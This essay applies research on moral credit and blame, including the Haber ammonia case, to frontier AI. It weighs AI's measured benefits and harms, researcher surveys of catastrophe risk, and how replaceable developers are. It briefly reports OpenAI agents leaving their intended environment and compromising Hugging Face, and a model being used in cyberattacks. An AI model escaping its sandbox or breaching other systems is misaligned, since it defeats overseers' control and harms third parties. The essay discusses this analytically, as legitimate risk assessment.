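Another, simpler reason praise is harder to earn is that everyone owes other people reasonable care. Failing to take that care is a wrong, but taking it is only the minimum, so a driver earns little praise for stopping at a red light.

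### Users of AI and the companies that make it

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, applied this to people who use language models. A model removes most of the effort of writing, but not the duty to check the result. A student who hands in a good exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit for it. Someone who carelessly publishes generated text deserves blame if its errors hurt people. Using such models at work could therefore lead to what they call achievement gaps, good results for which no human worker can claim credit.

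In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore to read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard model, or generated it with a personalised model further trained on Robin's own writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved for the outcome, from 0 to 100.

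The table shows the change in the average rating when Robin wrote the post with a model rather than without one. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the ratings for the post written without AI.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −19 | −4 | +11 | +13 |
| United States | −25 | −7 | +5 | +3 |
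| China | −12 | −7 | −3 | +2 |

Using a standard model clearly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries, but it increased Robin's blame in the United Kingdom and did not clearly reduce it in the other two. The remaining changes, including every change in credit for the personalised model, were small enough to be due to chance. In every country, participants gave Robin more blame for the harm than credit for the benefit. Earp and colleagues caution that this comparison may not mean much, because they measured credit and blame on different scales.

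Both papers are about users, and neither works out what credit or blame the model's developer deserves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say only that developers should stress that outputs may be inaccurate, attach disclaimers to text that may mislead, and improve their content moderation.

The point about blame also applies to developers, since people can be just as careless in building or releasing a model as in using one. But developers can claim credit on grounds that Robin could not. Some participants gave Robin little credit because the model had done the work, whereas a developer's staff put a great deal of effort and skill into making the model and can claim credit for a technical achievement. Whether they deserve moral praise depends on why they did the work, since a card-shuffling machine for a casino may take as much skill to design as a dialysis machine.

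The results for personalised models suggest that even technical credit is limited. Participants explained that Robin deserved more credit when the model drew on Robin's own writing. By the same reasoning, the people whose writing the developer used to train a standard model deserve some of the credit for what it writes.

There is a little evidence about how people divide blame between companies. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes an experiment about an oil spill in which one company made the decisions about a faulty rig and another installed it. Participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible. An AI developer resembles that company because it chooses what to build and when to release it, although its customers make decisions too.

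### The chairman who did not care

The best-known experiment on praise and blame for side effects is also about a company. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The other half read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent.

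Eighty-two per cent of those who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant who did not care what happened to his soldiers. When he knowingly sent them into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally, but when he knowingly moved them out of it, only 30 per cent said that was intentional.

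Participants also rated how much blame or praise the man deserved, from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4. If the same pattern held for inventors, one who foresaw both the harvests and the shells, and cared only about the royalties, would get heavy blame for the shells and little praise for the food.

The effect on the word "intentionally" is well established. *The Knobe Effect* lists replications with different stories, cultures and ages, and *Has the SEE been cancelled* also finds that a large body of research supports it. Researchers mostly dispute what the effect means. Knobe notes in a reply to his critics Adams and Steadman that they do not deny that people talk this way. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, object that the stories people read differ significantly from Knobe's abstract description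 of them. McGuire (2014) thinks the effect is an artefact, because experiments suggest that people use the concept this way only when they discuss hypothetical cases.

Most of this matters little for inventors, because the chairman can deserve blame whether or not "intentionally" is the right word for what he did. McGuire's objection would matter more if people's judgements of blame also changed outside hypothetical cases.

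Douven and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does concern praise and blame. They suggest that people judge the outcome and the attitude separately, then add the two judgements. Indifference is a fault in both versions of the story, so it increases the blame for the harm and cancels most of the praise for the help. People might then give the chairman little praise because he is callous, not because they apply a stricter standard to praise in general.

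To test this, they analysed ratings from 251 people, who read similar stories about a chairman, a mayor and a president. Some stories mentioned only the outcome, which the man had not known about in advance. Others mentioned only his indifference and did not say what the outcome was. The scale ran from −10 for the most blame to +10 for the most praise.

| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | −1.58 | +5.34 |
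| Indifference only | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| Both | −3.34 | +1.58 |

Adding the first two rows gives −4.83 for harm and +2.09 for help. The sum for help is close to the actual rating, but the sum for harm is about a point and a half too harsh. Douven and colleagues found that both gaps were small enough to be due to chance, and that the sum of a person's separate ratings accounted for about half of the variation in the overall ratings. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves the other half of the variation unexplained.

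The first row reverses the usual asymmetry. When the man showed no indifference, people praised him more for a benefit he had not foreseen than they blamed him for a harm he had not foreseen. Douven and colleagues think he deserves neither, and suggest that good news puts people in a mood to praise. If so, famous inventors probably get a lot of unearned praise, since billions of people have benefited from ammonia and very few know why Haber worked on it.

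### How people weigh a good act against a bad one

Johnson and Ahn (2021), in *Principles of moral accounting*, studied how people judge someone who does both good and harm. In nine studies, Americans on an online platform read about people who did something harmful and, in most versions, something good. They rated each person from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised). Each of the first four studies tested one principle and had between 82 and 137 participants after exclusions.

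The table uses littering to illustrate the principles. The last column gives the average difference in ratings, divided by how much that difference varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Principle | Who gets less blame | Who gets more blame | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial offsetting | Someone who drops 2 pounds of litter, then picks up 2 pounds | Someone who only drops it | 1.07 |
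| Diminishing sensitivity | Someone who drops 2 pounds, then picks up 4 | Someone who drops 2 pounds, then picks up 2 | 0.25 |
| Temporal asymmetry | Someone who litters, then cleans up | Someone who cleans up, then litters | about 0.6 |
| Act congruency | Someone who cleans up the neighbourhood where they littered | Someone who cleans up in another city | about 0.2 |

The good act removed much of the blame but not all of it. People who cleaned up exactly as much as they had dropped still got ratings below zero on average, although this varied a lot from story to story. Even those who cleaned up twice as much earned no praise overall.

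Johnson and Ahn conclude from the last principle that people weigh a good act against harm of the same kind, rather than keeping a single moral account for each person. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The effect was small, and when the good act had nothing to do with litter, such as mowing a neighbour's lawn, the extra blame could have been due to chance.

They think people are mainly judging character. Someone who was willing to litter may still be willing after cleaning up, and picking up twice as much reveals little more about their character. Cleaning up after littering suggests remorse, whereas littering after cleaning up suggests that the person felt entitled to do it. The later studies support this explanation. For the same harm and the same offset, participants blamed a regular volunteer at a homeless shelter less than someone who was cheating on a partner. They also gave somewhat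 less blame to people who felt guilt or shame. In a study of carbon offsets, opinions of the buyer's character predicted blame about seven times as strongly as the view that the act broke a moral rule.

Johnson and Ahn think judging character helps people decide whom to trust in future. On their view, as on the forward-looking views of Schlick and Smart, ordinary blame is an odd guide for judging dead inventors.

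The principles may help explain why the story of Alfred Nobel's obituary is so popular despite poor evidence for it. In the story, Nobel creates the peace prize after the harm and out of remorse, and the prize promotes the opposite of that harm. All three features made people more forgiving in these studies.

Johnson and Ahn tested harms ranging from littering to fraud, but nothing as grave as killing. They raise the possibility that some acts lead to a "moral bankruptcy" from which nobody can recover. Their participants also leaned left politically.

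A more important limit is that cleaning up is a separate act from littering, whereas ammonia synthesis was one invention with both good and bad effects. The two experiments lead to different predictions for such an invention. If bad effects weigh more than equal good ones, as Johnson and Ahn's results suggest, people would give some blame to the inventor of something that did equal good and harm. If people simply add, as Douven and colleagues propose, an indifferent chairman whose programme helped one forest and harmed another would get 5.34 − 1.58 − 3.25, or about +0.5. That is only a rough guess, since neither group tested such a case.

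### One balance or separate entries

People's habits of judgement do not settle whether praise can cancel blame. If we took the idea of a moral ledger literally and used the scale described earlier, a murder would count as minus ten and saving a life as plus nine. A lifeguard who had saved two swimmers and murdered his brother would then have a total of plus eight. He would still be guilty of murder, and no less guilty for having saved the swimmers. A judge might consider his record when deciding the sentence, but not when deciding whether he committed the murder or whether it was wrong. Even if both entries in the ledger are correct, their sum does not measure what he deserves for either act.

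Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, gives the most careful defence of the opposite view. In Foerster's example, Jeff, a vegetarian, works out that a year of eating meat would harm animals as much as a $200 donation to animal charities would help them. He would rather eat meat and give the money than do neither, so he starts eating meat and gives an extra $200 a year. Foerster assumes that eating meat is wrong, and asks whether the donation can make it permissible, or at least cancel the blame.

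Whether the donation makes eating meat permissible depends on the moral theory. Some consequentialists judge an act by whether it belongs to the best set of acts the person could perform. They would say that Jeff acts wrongly, because he could donate the money and remain a vegetarian. Others ask only what would happen if he did not eat meat. They would permit eating meat, because if he had not eaten it, he would have kept the $200 and the animals would have been no better off. Kantians, who think people must never treat others merely as a means, would say that helping one individual cannot make it permissible to mistreat another.

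On blame, Foerster asks whether Jeff ends up a morally worse person than if he had done neither thing. The answer depends heavily on his motive. If Jeff gives the money only to clear his own record, he earns no praise on accounts like Arpaly's, so nothing offsets the blame. If he is also moved by concern for animals, he earns some praise, and Foerster thinks an exceptionally good act could then earn enough to offset the blame. Someone who gave a kidney to a stranger might deserve a lot of praise even after losing 95 per cent of it for having mixed motives.

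Foerster may well be right that Jeff can end up no worse a person overall, but that does not mean Jeff deserves no blame for the harm he did to the animals. A biographer can fairly weigh someone's whole life and decide that they were a good person on balance. The people they wronged can accept that judgment and still blame them for the wrong.

Carbon offsets look like the best case for complete cancellation. Johnson and Ahn note that a return flight between New York and Los Angeles emits 1.3 tons of carbon dioxide per passenger, and that about seven trees, costing $13, can absorb it. The argument for cancellation is that the net result is the same as not flying, and that only the net result matters. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects both claims. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, defends offsets as permissible, although they probably shift some of the harm from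 one group of people to another. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue more generally that an act that reduces a risk can sometimes make up for one that created it.

Even if carbon offsets work perfectly, they are a poor model for most inventions. They take the carbon out of the air before it hurts anyone, but nothing an inventor does later can prevent a death that has already happened. The inventor can still do a greater good for somebody else. *Moral Indulgences* (Chan and Crummett, 2019) discusses this kind of case, in which a person does something wrong and tries to offset it with an optional act that does more good than the wrong did harm.

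The best reply to the idea of a single balance is that praise and blame depend on different facts. Ruth's blame for selling the drum depends on what she could have known about one customer and what she would have given up by turning him away. Any praise for the disinfectant depends on why she spent years developing it. If a diary proved that she had cared deeply about clean water all along, she would deserve much more praise for the disinfectant but the same blame for the sale.

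People seem to make some of these distinctions already. According to *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), how much weight people give to what a person was thinking and to what happened depends on whether they are judging wrongness, blame, punishment, praise or character.

Paying a debt and justifying an act both resemble cancellation. If Ruth compensates the twelve families, she may settle what she owes them, and they may forgive her, but she was still careless. Justification can apply when a single act does both good and harm. Foerster imagines someone blocking the way to five people in danger, so that you can rescue them only by stepping on his foot. Foerster does not count this as offsetting, because you could not have done the good without the harm. The rescue makes stepping on the foot permissible, so there is no blame to cancel. It would not excuse also stamping on the person's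 other foot because he annoyed you.

The 100,000 lives can justify selling the disinfectant, but not selling that drum. Similarly, the good expected from an invention can justify harm that nobody could have prevented without giving up the good, but not harm that the inventor could easily have avoided.

Haber therefore has to be judged separately for at least three choices: inventing the process, expanding the production of explosives, and running the gas programme. Any process that made ammonia for fertilizer could also have been used to make explosives, so the food he could expect it to produce helps justify the invention, and he deserves praise for inventing it to the extent that he wanted to feed people. But feeding people did not require the gas programme, so the food cannot justify it. The ammonia was not an attempt to make amends either, since it came six years before the first chlorine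 attack. A biographer may still conclude that Haber did the world far more good than harm, but he deserves as much blame for the gas as he would if he had never made any ammonia.

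## What good and harm has frontier AI done, and what is expected of it?

The measured effects of frontier AI, good and bad, are still small compared with the effects people predict. Synthetic ammonia, by contrast, has been used in farming and war for more than a century, so most of its good and harm has already happened. Frontier AI's measured effects should be counted separately from forecasts, because a cure expected by 2035 has not yet helped anyone.

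### Discoveries

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists programming, mathematics, research and working coherently for long stretches among the abilities of today's frontier AI. An ability does good only when somebody uses it for something worthwhile, so a model's exam results do not count as good it has done.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an early case of such use. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones go into the next round. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can check that result, but its value is hard to estimate. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which Google says recovers 0.7 per cent of its computing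 capacity worldwide. The value of that improvement is much easier to estimate, though most of it goes to Google.

Protein design has also produced a result that is not yet a benefit. In August 2025, OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported that a small specialised model had redesigned two of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural ones. This may lead to treatments, but until it does, they should be counted as expected benefits rather than actual ones.

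### Productivity and consumer benefit

The best evidence that AI makes people more productive comes from studies of particular jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. Because the rollout was gradual, the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with similar agents who did not have it yet, so the figure already accounts for what would have happened without the assistant.

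Gains of that kind are hard to find in national statistics. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the economy is entering a "harvest phase". On this view, firms first spend years reorganising their work around a new technology, which holds down measured productivity, and see the gains later. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, instead puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average.

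Rapid growth in output per hour may have little to do with AI, since output per hour also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that excludes this effect and that of added equipment. That measure grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 per cent.

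Spending on AI has had a clearer economic effect than using it. According to Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference. That would leave the boom responsible for about 46 per cent of the growth. Growth is also a poor measure of AI's benefit, because building a data centre adds to national output even if no one ever gets much use from it.

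*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, describes the usual order of events with a general-purpose technology. Better and cheaper products come first, then widespread adoption and investment, and only then measurable effects on productivity and jobs. So weak productivity figures in 2026 are not strong evidence about whether the gains will come, because they would look much the same either way.

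National output also leaves out most of the value of free services. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which over 12 months and about 82 million users gives a benefit of roughly $97 billion for 2024. This is probably the most direct estimate of consumer benefit, but it relies on people knowing what the service is worth to them. It also counts a student's relief at not having to write an essay as a gain.

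### Fraud, attacks, distress and jobs

Experiments are more informative about AI's effect on fraud than police totals, which include scams that criminals would have run without AI. Fred Heiding and colleagues sent each of 101 volunteers one of several kinds of phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into clicking a link. Of those who received an email that a language model had automatically written and personalised, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. Generic phishing emails got 12 per cent to click. The experiment shows that AI can produce skilled deception with little human work, but it does not measure financial losses, which also depend on how many criminals use AI and how well spam filters adapt.

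There is direct evidence that frontier AI has been used in cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. AI has also caused harm without a human attacker. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

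OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service this popular will have many such users. ChatGPT may have helped some of them and made others worse. To estimate the net effect, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

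In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen made that sort of comparison for jobs, using records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. They compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for one company cannot explain the result, but a general decline in hiring programmers after the pandemic might explain some of it. The harm of a lost job also differs from that of a fraud, because customers may gain from lower prices and the worker may find another job.

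These numbers measure clicks, break-ins, conversations and relative employment, so they can't be subtracted from the $97 billion. Converting them to a single unit would require a lot of guesswork.

### Software flaws in both columns

The ability to find flaws in software does both good and harm. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that AI agents can now discover and exploit flaws in real software, and that without safeguards this could enable cyberattacks at scale. But a company can use the same agents to search its own software for flaws before attackers do.

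*AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of US national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI. Respondents also saw many of AI's biggest opportunities in cyber work.

Defenders have more to do than attackers, who only need to find one flaw and write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, report it, get the software's maintainers to write and test a fix, and then wait for users to install it. AI speeds up finding the flaw more than it speeds up the later steps, which depend on busy people, many of them volunteers.

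A competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA shows the beginning of this gap. In the August 2025 final, the teams' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. These repairs could protect users only after the maintainers accepted them and users updated their software.

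Whether the ability does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up repair compared with attack. Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 unknown flaws, and without AI attackers would exploit 20 of them (2 per cent). With AI, attackers exploit 4 per cent of the flaws defenders have not yet repaired. If defenders repair 300 first, attackers exploit 28 of the remaining 700, so AI has made things worse. If defenders repair 600, attackers exploit only 16, so AI has made things better. The break-even point is 500 repairs. In general, if AI multiplies the share that attackers exploit by k, it reduces the number of flaws exploited only if defenders first repair more than 1 − 1/k of them.

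The number of publicly recorded software flaws is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. It may rise because software has become more dangerous or because defenders are finding more of the existing flaws. Better measures are how many flaws attackers exploit and how long the others remain unfixed.

Formal verification favours defenders more clearly, because an attacker gains very little from a proof that a program is safe. The proof is mathematical, can be checked by a computer, and shows that the program has some property, such as never reading memory it should not. Writing these proofs by hand takes so much expert labour that few projects have attempted it, but AI can do much of that work. A developer who wanted credit for the good side of this ability could put more effort into verification and repair than into finding flaws.

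### What AI researchers expect

The forecasts include outcomes far larger than anything measured so far. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that its capabilities might also accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

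*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest large survey to ask researchers for such a probability. AI Impacts, a research project, collected the results in 2024 from 1,580 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Over half thought AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Seventy-two per cent wanted more priority for AI safety research.

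The previous round, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. One version of the question asked how likely they thought future AI advances were to cause that outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The 2024 result implies a median of at least 10 per cent, but this may not be a real rise, since another version of the question already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023.

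Many of the people who gave these answers are optimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the full paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In a 2024 survey by University College London, 54 per cent of AI researchers saw more benefits than risks and only 9 per cent saw the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can expect AI to go well and still think it has a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster.

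### How far to trust the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out the case against relying on the AI Impacts surveys. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the questions were framed. If other sceptics also declined, the respondents would be more worried than researchers in general.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection. In 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15 per cent took part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The most useful check is the median among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5 per cent. These people are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction.

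That check is good evidence against one kind of bias, but if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 per cent may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Researchers who build AI systems also have no special training in predicting how those systems will affect the world. AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough estimates but argues, it seems rightly, that they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

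Some also suspect that the warnings are marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Alexander replies that most of the researchers surveyed were academics with no company affiliation. He also notes that Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the pioneers of deep learning, runs an AI company.

The answers do depend heavily on who is asked, though. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the question before the event began, and their mean was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, so their answers are better evidence about self-selection than about AI.

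Prominent individuals also disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent. Some of these estimates cover only extinction, while others include any permanent loss of human control. Sources can also differ on the same person's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, at 10 to 20 per cent, while Alexander quotes him as saying 10 to 50.

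### How a small probability can dominate the sum

A catastrophe can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation even if it is very unlikely. Suppose that frontier AI brings a benefit of B if it goes well and a loss of L if it ends in catastrophe, and that developing it raises the probability of catastrophe by p. Its expected value is

EV = (1 − p) × B − p × L

This is zero when p = B / (B + L). If the benefit is 1 unit and the loss from catastrophe is 1,000, the expected benefit and loss are equal when the project raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. Above that, the expected loss is greater. At 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 50 units and the expected benefit is 0.95.

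| Loss from catastrophe, if success is worth 1 | Break-even rise in probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percentage points |
| 20 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

With a loss of 1,000, it doesn't matter much whether the benefit from customer support is 15 per cent or 10. Doubling every measured benefit of AI would move the break-even point from only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

The survey answers are far above that point, and low participation cannot explain the whole difference. Even if the 85 per cent of researchers who did not take part in 2023 had all answered zero, the mean would be about 2.4 per cent, or 24 times the break-even figure. But this assumes that the answers reflect respondents' considered views. If people who write 5 per cent would, on reflection, accept 0.01 per cent, the sum becomes positive, as it already is on LeCun's estimate.

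The calculation also needs the difference in probability between a world with frontier AI and a world without it, which is not quite what the survey measures. If AI helped people prevent a pandemic that would otherwise have killed nearly everyone, that would have to be subtracted from the total. Nobody has good evidence about the step that worries many researchers most, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Conitzer argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how that would turn out.

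The size of the loss is just as uncertain, and more data would not settle it. Suppose success would save 8 million lives and catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The loss is then 1,000 times the benefit. On the total view of population, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived later. If that is 8 trillion people, the loss is about a million times the benefit, and a rise of 0.0001 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe is enough to cancel the good. On most person-affecting views, those future people would not count. The benefit might also be much larger than 8 million lives. If AI doubled the remaining healthy life of everyone alive, success might be about as good as catastrophe would be bad, and the expected benefit would then exceed the expected loss even if the probability of catastrophe were 40 per cent.

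IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent of the national security professionals surveyed in spring and summer 2026 put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in the field. Each person's limit is in effect a break-even point. Their answers depend on their values as well as on what they know about AI, so they don't settle the question for someone who values the future differently.

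A positive sum would not be enough to justify going ahead at full speed, because slowing down might be better. Suppose that slowing down would forfeit a fifth of the benefit, or 0.2 units. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, slowing down is still worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly want governments and companies to have the means to gain time if they need it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned went further and favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone can hold that view without knowing whether the full sum is positive, if they think that waiting would lower the risk by enough to outweigh the lost benefit.

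## Would frontier AI have come without any one developer?

Any one frontier developer is probably much easier to replace today than Haber was in 1909. At least three companies have models of similar ability, and others are only months behind. But these gaps measure how quickly companies can follow a leader, and those companies might have taken much longer without one.

### How far behind the others are

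A model's lag is usually measured as the number of days between its release and the earlier day when a competitor first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for models whose learned parameters anyone can download, using an index of test results. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is the better guide to how long catching up takes, and the 93-day figure is the better guide to how far behind open models are now.

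The same method works for rival companies. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October and scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1. According to Raschka's figures, Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September, so Google reached that score about six weeks later.

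| Model | Whose score it matched | What the tests covered | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Claude Fable 5.1 | General ability | About 6 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, Chinese) | Claude Fable 5.1 | General ability | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (open, US) | Claude Fable 5 | General ability | 175 days |

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

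These lag estimates could be wrong in several ways. They cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Test scores may also overstate how capable the followers' models are. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. Which model leads also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra first in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software.

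The lags may be getting shorter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic). The time open models took to catch up with the first closed model halved from each era to the next. Two halvings are only weak evidence about the next era.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months accounts for very little of the good that AI may do in the long run. Suppose the yearly benefit grows steadily from zero for 50 years, and that without one developer the benefits would have come three months later. The world would lose about 1 per cent of the total benefit if the delay lasted all 50 years, or about 0.1 per cent if rivals closed the gap after five.

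A small share of AI's benefits can still be a lot of good. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented 10 million deaths a year, having them three months earlier would save 2.5 million lives. But a developer that sped them up by three months could not claim credit for all the deaths they ever prevented.

The same discount applies to most of the harm. If one company had never released a chatbot, scammers would soon have used another company's. The exception is harm that depends on how the companies compete. A developer may lead its rivals to test less by making them hurry, or to test more by setting a good example.

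That effect could easily outweigh the value of the head start. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as success would be good, 1 per cent of the benefit is worth as much as a 0.001 percentage point change in the probability of catastrophe. On those figures, whether a developer's existence was good for the world depends almost entirely on whether it made the race safer.

### Followers who copy the leader

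Cloutier and colleagues describe how other labs close the gap. After one lab releases an impressive new model, the others work out what that lab did and build the same thing into their own models. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

A three-month lag may therefore be the time it takes to copy an advance, and making the same advance independently could take far longer. Georges Claude and Luigi Casale had a similar advantage with ammonia, since they knew that BASF had already made the reaction work. Suppose a follower needs three months to copy a method but would need two years to invent it. The leader brought the method forward by two years if nobody else was working on it, but by only six months if another leading lab would have had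 it six months later.

Leaders also speed up their followers by showing investors that a product can make money. Amodei, whose company is one of the leaders, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Another effect makes a developer more replaceable than the lag suggests. If a company had never existed, most of its staff, chips and money would have gone elsewhere. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some of them might have stayed and sped up its work. Nobody has measured these effects, so the lags are only a rough guide to what would have happened without a particular company.

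### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020, has tried to work out publicly whether his contribution to AI did more good than harm. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano set out his reasons for the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023.

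The expected benefit was progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Christiano thought the simplest plausible strategies involve people evaluating what a system does, so it made sense to try one and find out where it fails. He did not think all RLHF research was automatically good.

RLHF may have done harm by making models more useful and so speeding up the whole field. Christiano thought this effect was small because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and other quick fixes could solve many of the obvious problems. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it.

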